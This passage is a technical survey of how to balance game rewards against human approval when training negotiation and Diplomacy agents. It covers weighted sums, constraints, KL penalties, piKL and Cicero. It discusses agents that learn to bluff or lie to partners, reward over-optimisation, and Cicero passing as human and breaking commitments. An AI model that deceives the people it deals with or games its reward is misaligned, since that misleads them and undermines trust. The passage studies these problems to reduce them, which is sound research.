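*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested a normalised sum on a simulated robot that drives around obstacles. People compared pairs of routes in 350 queries and ticked the reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or smoothness. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers and added its score to the task reward with a weight of 0.2. The robot's success rate rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. The test covered only four obstacle layouts and involved no language, but it shows that a preference signal can also improve the task result, perhaps because it rewards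 good driving at every step.

### Sweeping the weight

No formula gives the right value of *w*. The developer can train one agent for each of several weights, then measure every agent's game score and approval with partners and raters that took no part in the training. The developer discards an agent if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining agents are an estimate of the Pareto front, and the developer can use them to see how much approval falls with each further gain in game score.

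However, a sweep can miss good agents. Suppose training can produce three policies. The frank policy tells its partner what it values, the firm one doesn't reveal its values but never lies, and the bluffing one lies about them. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Game score | Rating | *R* at *w* = 0.5 | *R* at *w* = 0.6 | *R* at *w* = 2/3 | *R* at *w* = 0.7 | *R* at *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
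| Frank | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.660 | 0.640 |
| Firm | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0.670 |
| Bluffing | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.667 | 0.690 | 0.760 |

Frank has the highest combined reward at every weight below 2/3, and bluffing has the highest at every weight above it. Firm beats frank only when *w* is above 0.71 and beats bluffing only when *w* is below 0.64, so no weight selects it. Yet neither frank nor bluffing is better than firm on both rewards, since frank scores lower in the game and bluffing gets a lower rating. A developer who tries *w* in steps of 0.1 would get an honest agent up to 0.6 and a lying one from 0.7 on, and would not find out that firm exists as a compromise.

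On a plot of the two measures, firm lies below the straight line from frank to bluffing. A weighted sum can reach only points on the outer edge, so no weight selects firm. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, state a theorem that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if some weight makes it the best choice. That holds only when the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning that every point on the line between two achievable outcomes is also achievable. The outcomes of the three policies alone do not form a convex set.

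Mixing policies at random makes the set of achievable average scores convex, but it also lets a mixture beat the firm policy. An agent that bluffs in 40% of its conversations and is frank in the rest averages 0.72 in the game and 0.56 in ratings, both higher than firm's averages. It may still not be the better agent, because it deceives two in five of its partners.

A different way of combining the signals can find firm without mixing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained question-answering assistants on the geometric mean of a score for the user's welfare and one for the model's. If either score is zero, so is the reward. A weighted version for a game agent would be

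$$R = G^{\,w}\,P^{\,1-w}$$

At *w* = 0.75, the geometric mean is 0.659 for firm, 0.645 for frank and 0.618 for bluffing, and firm scores highest for any *w* between 0.71 and 0.80. The formula requires non-negative scores, and it gives a failed negotiation zero even if the agent was polite. In a user study, Zhu and colleagues found an 11.3% improvement in satisfaction, but their assistants had also learned to reason about payoffs before answering, so the result does not isolate the effect of the geometric mean.

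### Setting a limit instead

Many developers would find it easier to name a minimum rating than an exchange rate. Suppose that the rating must be at least 0.5 and the agent should score as high as it can within that limit. For simplicity, assume that all of a policy's conversations get the same rating. If the limit applies to each conversation, it excludes the bluffing policy, and the firm policy is the best remaining choice, scoring 0.70 against 0.60 for the frank policy.

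If the limit applies only to the average rating, an agent that is frank in half its conversations and bluffs in the other half beats firm. Its average rating is exactly 0.5, which meets the limit, and its average score is 0.75, but it lies to half the people it meets. A developer who writes "at least 0.5" therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the average or to each conversation.

Most training methods enforce the average. They use a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets the price of missing the limit. Training maximises

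$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[P]-0.5\big),\qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and adjusts λ as it goes. After each round of policy updates, the developer measures the average rating and applies

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(0.5-\bar P)\big)$$

where *P̄* is the average rating in that round and η is a step size. Low ratings make approval more valuable, and high ratings make it less so. For any fixed λ, the agent is training on a weighted sum with *w* = 1/(1 + λ). The multiplier therefore finds a suitable weight automatically, but it has the same blind spot as the sweep.

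The three policies show this if η is 0.5, λ starts at 0, and each round ends with the best policy for the current λ. The agent bluffs for four rounds while λ climbs from 0 to 0.45, and λ then reaches 0.6. In the fifth round, the frank policy is best. Its rating of 0.8 is above the limit, so λ falls back to 0.45 and the agent bluffs again. It then keeps alternating between the two policies. The agent meets the limit on average over many rounds, but a developer who stops training keeps only the latest policy, which is frank after round seven and bluffs after round eight. Real policies change more gradually, though λ pushes them in the same directions.

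*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to multipliers in general because their guarantee holds only for an average, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model into one usable policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the latest policy converges. This would stop the swings, but the limit would still apply to an average.

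The best-known use of multipliers in language models is Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Dai and colleagues. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it trains one model of helpfulness and another of harm on separate human labels, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold. A game agent could use the game score in place of helpfulness and a count of broken promises in place of harm. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than standard RLHF, because it has to train the policy and adjust the multiplier at the same time.

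To enforce a limit in every conversation, the developer can subtract a penalty from each conversation that falls short:

$$R = G - k\,\max(0,\ 0.5-P)$$

With *k* at 1, firm scores 0.70 while frank and bluffing both score 0.60, and mixing the policies gains nothing. If *k* is below 2/3, bluffing scores higher than firm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a penalty of this shape, with a fixed size instead of a multiplier, but applies it to the expected cost, so an even mixture of frank and bluffing would incur no penalty.

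A limit on each conversation also needs a score that is reliable for a single conversation. One reader's rating rarely is, but a check for broken promises may be. For a limit on the average, the developer should allow for chance. If 200 conversations average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a one-sided 95% confidence bound puts the true average at 0.491 or higher, so the developer can't yet be 95% confident that the agent meets a minimum of 0.5. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two newer methods that go beyond the plain average. HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

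### When more reward stops being better

Sometimes the developer needs to set a maximum for a reward as well as a minimum. A learned reward model is a useful guide only up to a certain score, beyond which the agent finds messages that score well but that people like less. Constrained RLHF, a method by Moskovitz and colleagues, trains the agent to reach that score and stay there.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the procedure and a reimplementation with a single reward model. The researchers trained agents to maximise the reward model without a KL penalty and compared their scores with those from a more trusted "gold" evaluator. The comparison identified the proxy point, the reward beyond which higher scores no longer mean better behaviour. They then trained an agent to stay close to the starting model while bringing its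 reward to the proxy point. The multiplier on the reward ranges from −1 to 1, so the reward can count against the agent when it exceeds that point.

Moskovitz and colleagues keep the multiplier in that range with a smooth function, tanh. In the reimplementation, tanh made the multiplier react too slowly and stay high for too long after the agent had met its target, so the researchers clipped the multiplier to the range instead.

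The same idea applies to the outcome reward whenever a simulated partner produces it. Lewis and colleagues' combined agent, for instance, did far better against its training partner than against people. A developer could test saved versions of the agent against people, note the training score at which results against people stop improving, and use that score as the ceiling. This requires more human testing, and the ceiling is valid only for that partner and game.

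### Adding a written rule to the game payoffs

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model on a game payoff and a moral rule together. The researchers supplied the rule instead of using human ratings, so the experiment tests whether the model follows stated values rather than human approval of its behavior.

The agent, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The prompt showed the previous round. It called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game.

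The researchers compared four rewards. The game reward was the agent's own payoff. The deontological reward was −3 for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The combined reward was the agent's payoff minus 3 for each breach of the deontological rule. All four also gave −6 for any answer that was not a legal move.

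Within a round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. A penalty of 3 turns that gain into a loss of 2 when the opponent has just cooperated, and changes nothing when the opponent has just defected. An agent that looks only at the current round should therefore copy its opponent's last move. By the same reasoning, a penalty of 0.9 would not change the agent's choice, but one of 1.1 would reverse it, the same sort of jump as at *w* = 2/3.

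Tennant and colleagues trained each agent for 1,000 episodes against a tit-for-tat opponent, which copies the agent's last move, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. With the game reward, the agent learned to defect. With the combined reward, it cooperated and defected about equally often but learned not to defect against a cooperator. With the deontological reward alone, it learned to prefer cooperation in general, although the rule did not require this.

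The agent did not learn to play well from the game reward, though. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects soon earns 1 point a round, while one who always cooperates earns 3. The agent seems to have learned from each round's payoff and missed the effect of its move on the next round. Part of the conflict between payoff and morality in this experiment therefore comes from the short horizon, since a reward based on the whole game would also have favoured cooperation.

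The rule carried over to four other matrix games with new names for the moves. But when the researchers swapped the meanings of the original names, the model's behaviour changed, so its learning was partly tied to those particular words. The utilitarian agent almost always cooperated, even in a game where defecting was better for both players. In these tests, agents trained on a moral reward alone stayed closer to the moral standards than the agent trained on the combined reward.

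The experiment is good evidence that training on a simple sum of rewards can teach a small language model to keep a simple rule while it also pursues points. Tennant and colleagues used only one penalty size for the combined reward, so their results don't show a Pareto front between points and rule-keeping. Their agents chose moves but wrote no messages. A rule about dialogue would need a way to detect breaches, and if a checker catches only half of them, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same average effect.

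### Changing the reward or changing the partner

A negotiation agent can also take the other side's result into account. Lewis and colleagues had found that agents trained against an easy partner in Deal or No Deal drive people away. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried two remedies for this problem in the same game.

One was to change the reward, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe how people behave. If *x* is the agent's points and *y* is the partner's, the reward is

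$$U = x - a\,\max(0,\,y-x) - b\,\max(0,\,x-y)$$

where *a* is the cost of falling behind the partner and *b* is the cost of getting ahead. The selfish agent has both at 0. The fair agent has both at 0.75, so it loses three quarters of any gap between the two results. In the invented negotiation, the fair reward is 3.0 for the curt demand, 5.5 for the bluff and 7.25 for the friendly remark, whereas the selfish reward is highest for the bluff.

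The other remedy kept the selfish reward but changed the training partner, which is usually a copy of the imitation agent. That copy gives in easily, and Chawla and colleagues think this is because most of the human conversations it learned from ended in agreement. They replaced it with an agent they had already trained to be selfish, and gave both sides zero points if the two had not agreed within 20 messages. The agent being trained could then learn that it loses points by being stubborn.

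Pairing each of two rewards with each of three partners produced six agents. About 100 people played each agent, one game per person. Failed deals counted as zero.

| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation agent | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
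| Fair | Imitation agent | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The differences in the agents' own points were not statistically significant, so the study found no sign that the fair reward reduced the agent's points. The selfish agents won more per completed deal (6.79 against 6.28) but lost that advantage by completing fewer deals. People who played the fair agents earned more, were more satisfied with the outcome and liked the agent better. Among the selfish agents, the one with the selfish partner got the best ratings, close to those of the fair agents.

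This evidence is unusually direct because the people who negotiated with the agents also rated them. It shows that the training partner can cause a conflict between points and approval. In that case, training with a more realistic partner may fix the problem without a preference reward.

The fair reward can also favor a deal that is worse for both players. In one of the published conversations, the selfish agent with the selfish partner reached a deal worth 7 to itself and 10 to the person. Under the fair reward, that deal scores 4.75, while an even split of 5 and 5 scores 5. An agent penalized for any gap in points may therefore turn down good trades. If the developer simply wants the partner to do well, adding a share of the partner's points to the agent's reward, as Liao and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

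The study used small neural networks, and its players were all English speakers in the United States. Chawla and colleagues also tried to train one agent against a variety of partners, but training became unstable.

### Letting a language model write the extra reward

People often state preferences in words, such as "be a little more patient with beginners", but cannot say what weight they mean. VORTEX, Xiong and Tambe's system, uses a language model to turn such a request into a reward. It leaves the existing task reward unchanged and adds the new one as a second term, a technique called reward shaping.

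The main test was a simulated health programme that could call 400 of 800 mothers in each round, with a solver choosing whom to call. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a preference such as "favour low-income mothers" and wrote a small bonus or penalty for each of six features, including high and low income. The solver then worked out a new plan. VORTEX compared the result with the previous round and added a written description of the change to the next prompt, for example that coverage had risen while the total reward had fallen slightly.

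Adding a preference raised the share of calls that went to low-income mothers from 22% to 75%, but lowered the total reward. A rival method that let the language model write the entire reward was less stable, and its task performance fell sharply in one run. For a game agent, these results favour keeping the game score fixed and letting the language model write only an added term, such as a bonus for answering the partner's question.

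VORTEX still uses an exchange rate, although users never specify one. The rate is the size of the bonus, which the language model picks within a range that the prompt suggests. The proof that the process reaches a good trade-off assumes that the written feedback points in roughly the right direction, but a log in the paper casts some doubt on this assumption. In that run, the first round reached 53.3% coverage, above the 50% target. The feedback included both a report of success and advice to increase the bonus "to reach 50% coverage".

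Another obstacle is the computation needed for each new reward, since the solver can recompute a plan but a language-model game agent needs further training. So VORTEX is a promising way to draft a preference reward, but its results on allocating calls are weak evidence about dialogue.

### Taking turns, and which signal goes first

The developer can train on one signal and then the other instead of combining them in each update, as Lewis and colleagues did to limit language drift. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared several schedules in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*.

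The experiments used two cooperative games with a speaker and a listener. In one, the speaker described an object's properties and the listener reconstructed the object. In the other, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener picked it out from ten photographs. Supervised updates taught the networks to copy example messages, and self-play updates rewarded them for succeeding together.

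Starting with the examples worked better than starting with self-play. Two networks that begin with self-play invent their own code. Later training on the examples corrects only the words that appear in them, so two words can end up with the same meaning. Networks that start with the examples can use self-play to work out the words missing from the examples.

In the photograph game, schedules that kept alternating between examples and self-play did much better than one block of each, because self-play undid part of what the networks had learned from the examples. A round of self-play usually lowered the listener's accuracy on English descriptions, and the next round of examples more than made up for the loss. Freezing the speaker for part of the training helped slightly. The alternating schedules performed similarly, and Lowe and colleagues were unsure whether the ranking would hold elsewhere.

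These networks started with no language. A modern model has learned from human text before it plays its first game, so starting with human examples is already normal practice. The repeated loss and recovery is more relevant today, because outcome training can still gradually undo what the model learned earlier.

In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite order with agents that use no language. Their method, ALIGN-GAP, starts with an agent that already plays well and then adapts it to a preferred style. They tested it on simulated walking and running bodies and two Atari games.

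The researchers trained a reward model to score segments of "human" play above segments of the agent's play, so it measures how closely play resembles the "human" examples rather than whether people approve of it. Most of this data did not come directly from people. For the simulated bodies, the "humans" were other agents trained with altered rewards. For Atari, the researchers sorted existing replay data into styles, with only ten episodes per style.

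Switching abruptly to the new reward often destroyed what the agent had learned. ALIGN-GAP counters this in two ways. It subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have received in the same situations, so training concentrates on what the agent has yet to learn. It also shifts gradually from the game reward to this adjusted preference reward:

$$R_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,G_t + \alpha_t\,P_t$$

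where α rises from 0 to 1 over the course of training. This is a weighted sum whose weight moves.

In one running task, the target style scored about 105 points. An agent that switched straight to the reward model ended near zero, while ALIGN-GAP came within one point of the target. Across 12 tasks with simulated bodies, the full method matched the target style best in 10, and the version without the gradual shift never came first. Increasing α in a straight line or along a curve gave similar results, so the exact schedule seems to matter less than avoiding a sudden jump.

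The researchers measure success by how well the agent matches the target style, even when that style scores poorly. In another running task, the target style gave no weight to moving forward and earned only 2.2 points. ALIGN-GAP lowered an agent's score from 103 to about 1.3, which is a success by this measure. A developer who wants an agent to move toward the preferred style and still play well should stop raising α before it reaches 1, or set a minimum game score.

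Tennant and colleagues also tried switching abruptly from the game reward to a moral reward halfway through training, so that agents would forget their earlier strategy. The agents partly unlearned defection, but during training they did not become as cooperative as agents trained on the moral reward from the start. In later tests, the two groups played similarly.

The main risk is that the later stage undoes the earlier one. The agent may lose its normal language, honesty or patience if outcome training comes last, or forget how to win if preference training does. Developers will miss either loss if they watch only the measure being trained, because it will be rising. Alternating between the two limits both losses, but the finished agent leans towards whichever signal it trained on last. For an agent built on a chat model, outcome training is already the later stage unless the developer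 adds another stage after it. Developers who alternate should save versions from both halves of the cycle and test each on both game score and human ratings. A KL penalty, covered in the next section, works against the loss of earlier training during every update.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wins against its training partner, but people walk away | Change the partner, and give zero for failed deals | The new partner has habits of its own |
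| The developer can accept a range of trade-offs | Weighted sum with fixed scales, and a sweep of *w* | A small change in *w* causes a large change in behaviour |
| The sweep finds only extremes | Weighted geometric mean, or a penalty below a minimum rating | The result depends heavily on the scale or the minimum |
| The average rating must reach a minimum | Lagrange multiplier | Good conversations pay for bad ones |
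| A rule must hold in every conversation | Penalty for each breach, larger than the breach can earn | The checker misses breaches |
| People can state the preference only in words | A language model drafts an extra reward | The model picks the exchange rate unseen |
| The agent already plays well and the preference data arrive later | Gradual shift towards the preference reward | The agent loses skill |

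Developers should first try to improve the training partner, because Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that a better partner can raise both measures without anyone having to choose how to weigh one against the other. If a conflict remains, developers should separate what the agent must never do from what people merely like less. Lying about being human should be ruled out by a limit, since no number of extra points would justify it, while bluntness can be included in a weighted sum.

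For most projects, trying a weighted sum at three to five different weights is a sensible first experiment. It is easy to set up and shows how steep the trade-off is. If two neighbouring weights produce very different agents, the developer should read transcripts from both before trying values in between, because there may be a compromise that no weight can produce. A multiplier is worth the extra complexity when the required average is clear and the developer can measure it often. With only a few hundred ratings, fixed weights are better because noise in the ratings would keep pushing the multiplier up and down.

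## Keeping the agent close to human play while it maximises the game score

A developer with thousands of recorded human games can use them as the preference signal instead of collecting ratings. The agent maximises its game score minus a KL penalty for moving away from an imitation policy trained on those games. This is another weighted sum, but unlike a high rating, resemblance to human play may also help the agent score higher in games with human partners, because it can anticipate their habits. Researchers at Meta developed most of the method on Diplomacy in 2021 and 2022.

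### Why self-play is not enough

Self-play works well in chess and Go because they have two players and one player's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game like this, some strategy avoids losing on average whatever the opponent does, and suitable self-play methods converge to it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power. Cooperation depends on conventions, and people use only a few of the many that may work equally well.

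Hu and Sadigh (2023) illustrate this with a toy game, Say-Select, in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 and which are worth −1. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob, who cannot see the values, picks a ball or ends the game. Once Bob has picked a ball, it is worth −1. Most people would expect Bob to pick the ball with the number Alice says, and to end the game when she repeats a number. But five numbers can stand for five balls in 120 ways, and each of these codes earns a perfect score if both players share it. Self-play may settle on any of them, while a person who joins later will probably try only the obvious one.

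DORA, an agent from 2021, shows the same problem in a full-sized game. It learned gunboat Diplomacy, the version without messages, from self-play alone. On each turn, one network proposed likely orders for every player, and another estimated the value of the resulting positions. A search then looked for an equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own policy, and both networks trained on the results. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with agents other than itself.

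When DORA later played 50 games against people, it averaged 13% of the available score, slightly below the 14.3% that seven equal players would each average. It ranked 32nd of 43 participants. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed a sample of its games without knowing which agent had played them. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once and did not consider that they might turn against it.

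An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it during unconstrained self-play. DNVI, a related agent, started with networks trained on human games and then trained much as DORA did. Its moves became less like human ones, and it averaged only 15% against a mixed population of other agents. Two agents trained throughout with a penalty for departing from human play averaged 28% and 29% in the same test.

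### How piKL trades points against resemblance

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the penalty that those agents use. Its algorithm, piKL, applies the penalty while the agent plans its move. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the imitation policy gives to action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the expected game score of that action. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises average *Q* minus λ times the KL divergence of π from τ. This is the usual objective with a KL penalty, with the game score as the reward.

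At the best policy, the quantity *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) is the same for every action. If it were higher for one action than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Solving for π(*a*) and making the probabilities sum to one gives

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

In a real game, *Q*(*a*) depends on what the other players do, and they are choosing at the same time. piKL therefore plans in rounds. In each round, every simulated player draws an action from its current policy. The algorithm keeps a running average, *Q*ᵗ(*a*), of what each action would have earned against the actions the others drew. The next policy is

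$$\pi^{t}(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right)$$

where κ is a temperature that keeps the early rounds varied and shrinks towards zero. After many rounds it has almost no effect, and the formula becomes the previous one.

Suppose an agent can send an honest message with an expected score of 0.6 or a bluff with an expected score of 1.0. People in this position are honest 90% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the honest message gets a weight of 0.9 × *e*⁶, or 363, and the bluff gets 0.1 × *e*¹⁰, or 2,203, so the agent bluffs about 86% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the weights are 2.99 and 0.74, and it bluffs about 20% of the time. The two messages are equally likely when λ is about 0.18. No value of λ makes the agent bluff less than 10% of the time, because the penalty only pulls it towards the human rate of bluffing.

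Staying close to human play lowers the agent's score in this example, but not in Say-Select, where all 120 codes earn the same score and even a tiny λ favours the one people use. A weak penalty can therefore be enough to make the agent choose a human convention, but stopping it from making a profitable bluff takes a strong one.

λ also has to suit the scale of the scores. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, and one set of orders is often only slightly better than another. At λ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies an action's probability relative to the alternative by about 1.1. At λ = 0.001, the same advantage multiplies it by about 22,000.

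Jacob and colleagues tried several values of the penalty weight λ in gunboat Diplomacy. The planner considered up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and the researchers measured how often it predicted human orders and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, the penalty raised the score by about 5% and prediction accuracy by about 6% compared with search without a penalty.

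This result is limited because the opponents were imitations of people. Still, in chess and Go, a similar search won more than 85% of games against the plain imitation model and predicted human moves better. Players plan ahead, so a model that also plans can resemble them more closely than one that only copies their moves.

### A lower λ for the agent than for other people

People differ in how closely they follow common habits. Bakhtin and colleagues' extension, DiL-piKL, allows for this by replacing the single λ with a probability distribution. In each planning round, every simulated player draws a λ from this distribution. A higher λ makes the player follow convention more closely and look less hard for the best move.

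The agent then picks its own move with a low λ, so it plays less conventionally than it expects other people to. In the example with two messages, suppose it assumes that half the population has a λ of 0.5 and half has 0.1. If the values of the messages stay the same, it expects a typical player to bluff about 53% of the time, but it bluffs 86% of the time itself.

A simpler approach is to train the agent to exploit an imitation policy that copies human players, which is roughly what BRBot does. But an imitation policy makes some blunders that people would avoid, and the agent may learn to rely on those blunders. In DiL-piKL, the simulated players also take the value of their moves into account, so they make fewer serious mistakes.

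Meta's gunboat agent Diplodocus uses this method in both training and play. When it plans, it gives the other players λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but usually plays with 0.0001 itself. At that value, its own penalty does little more than break ties. Human play influences it mainly through its predictions of other players and through training games in which every player had a penalty. On the first turn, Diplodocus uses higher values so that its openings are more varied and closer to human ones.

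Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour to discourage collusion. The table shows the four agents and the best-ranked person. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and corrects for the strength of their opponents and the powers they played. The ± figures are one standard error.

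| Participant | Average score | Rank | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 2 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 50 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 50 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 50 |

The tournament is good evidence that a Diplomacy agent needs a model of human play. Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 points, almost three times the standard error of the difference. It beat BRBot by only 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the tournament does not show that DiL-piKL is better than simply exploiting an imitation policy. Games among agents are better evidence that it is, since Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% in them and BRBot 18%. The researchers caution that the results do not prove Diplodocus is stronger than the best human players. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned, which adds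 some uncertainty.

The three experts who reviewed the games each named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. One expert judged Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another, who saw different games, called it very weak.

### How Cicero turns plans into messages

Gunboat agents never have to explain themselves or persuade anyone, but Cicero plays Diplomacy with free conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how it connects a language model to a piKL planner. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. It was first trained on internet text, then learned to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

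Imitation alone would produce plausible messages without a purpose. Cicero therefore gives its language model a plan, called an intent, before the model writes a message. The intent lists the orders Cicero means to give and the orders it hopes the other player will give. If Cicero is playing Italy and plans to enter Bulgaria with its partner's help, the model may ask the partner for support there.

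To train this, the researchers had to attach a plan to every human message. The orders a player eventually gave were a poor label, because the player might have been lying or changed their mind later. So the researchers trained a separate model to predict orders from the conversation up to that message, using only cases in which a lie detector classified the player as truthful. On a small test set, its plans matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

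During a game, Cicero goes through the following steps:

1. An imitation policy reads the board and the conversation and predicts what each player would normally do.
2. The planner runs DiL-piKL with that policy as τ, so it considers both what the conversation suggests and what would benefit each player.
3. Cicero chooses its own orders by maximising *u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), where *u* is the expected score and λ is 0.003. This is lower than the λ it uses to predict other players.
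4. For the other player's half of the plan, Cicero takes the orders that player might realistically give and picks the set that is best for Cicero.
5. The language model writes messages that fit the plan, and filters reject the bad ones.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. Messages change what it expects other players to do, but they do not make it accept a bad deal. In one published example, Cicero plays France and suggests to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and it pulls back too. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero leaves two centres undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place.

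One of Cicero's message filters uses 16 classifiers to detect nonsense, and it caught 83% of the nonsensical messages in a small test. Another removes messages that make the planned orders seem less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but rejected 24% of all messages. A third runs the planner again as if Cicero had already sent the message, and rejects messages that would lower its expected score. For example, this prevents Cicero from telling an enemy where it plans to attack. Experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to those it rejected 62% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

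The plans made more difference. Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. When the model was given only the conversation, 76% of its messages were consistent with Cicero's plan. Adding the state of the board raised this to 83%, and adding the plan as well raised it to 93%. Together, the two additions raised the share of messages that experts judged especially good from 21% to 37%.

The researchers never trained Cicero's language model directly on game results. Simulating whole conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so they trained the value function on games without messages. The outcome reward affects Cicero's messages only through the choice of plan and the final filter. This protects the language from drift, but Cicero never learns from experience which way of asking works best.

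In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league in which players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players did not know they were playing against an AI, and no message during the games showed that anyone had realised.

### A second look at Cicero's conversation

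A good score does not show that the messages caused it, and earlier tests among copies of Cicero had found that messages made almost no difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people to see how well Cicero persuades, how honest it is and whether people recognise it. Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero took the other seats. Unlike the league players, these people knew that some opponents were bots.

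Before each round of talks, the players entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked their own lies and judged whether each message they received was truthful. To count broken commitments and persuasion, a program translated messages into the orders they mentioned. It counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player adopted a suggested order that was not in their original plan.

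Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. It averaged more supply centres than the human players with every power, by margins ranging from 6.9 centres for Austria to 0.2 for Italy.

Its conversation was less impressive:

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
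|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as likely to follow another person's suggestion as one from Cicero. They also thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. Using these judgements as a preference signal would therefore have penalised Cicero for lies it probably didn't tell.

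Suspicion of bots may explain part of both results, since the players knew some of their opponents were bots. They also lied to Cicero more often, marking 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to it as lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of about 2,280 messages to other people (2.0%).

Only about half the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, so the small differences between the rates of broken commitments are uncertain. The program detected persuasion more reliably, with 81% of the flagged cases correct. Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that players could reliably identify Cicero, with an F-score of 0.81 by the end of the game. An F-score combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of bots found. But bots held most of the seats, so if the measure treats bots as the class to find, a player who labelled every opponent a bot would also score about 0.8.

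The two studies are compatible. Cicero planned well enough to win, and its messages passed as human when nobody was looking for a bot, but its success is much weaker evidence that it had learned to negotiate.

### DipLLM, a language model that learns from piKL

Cicero's language model writes messages, and separate networks help choose the moves. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose the moves itself in gunboat Diplomacy.

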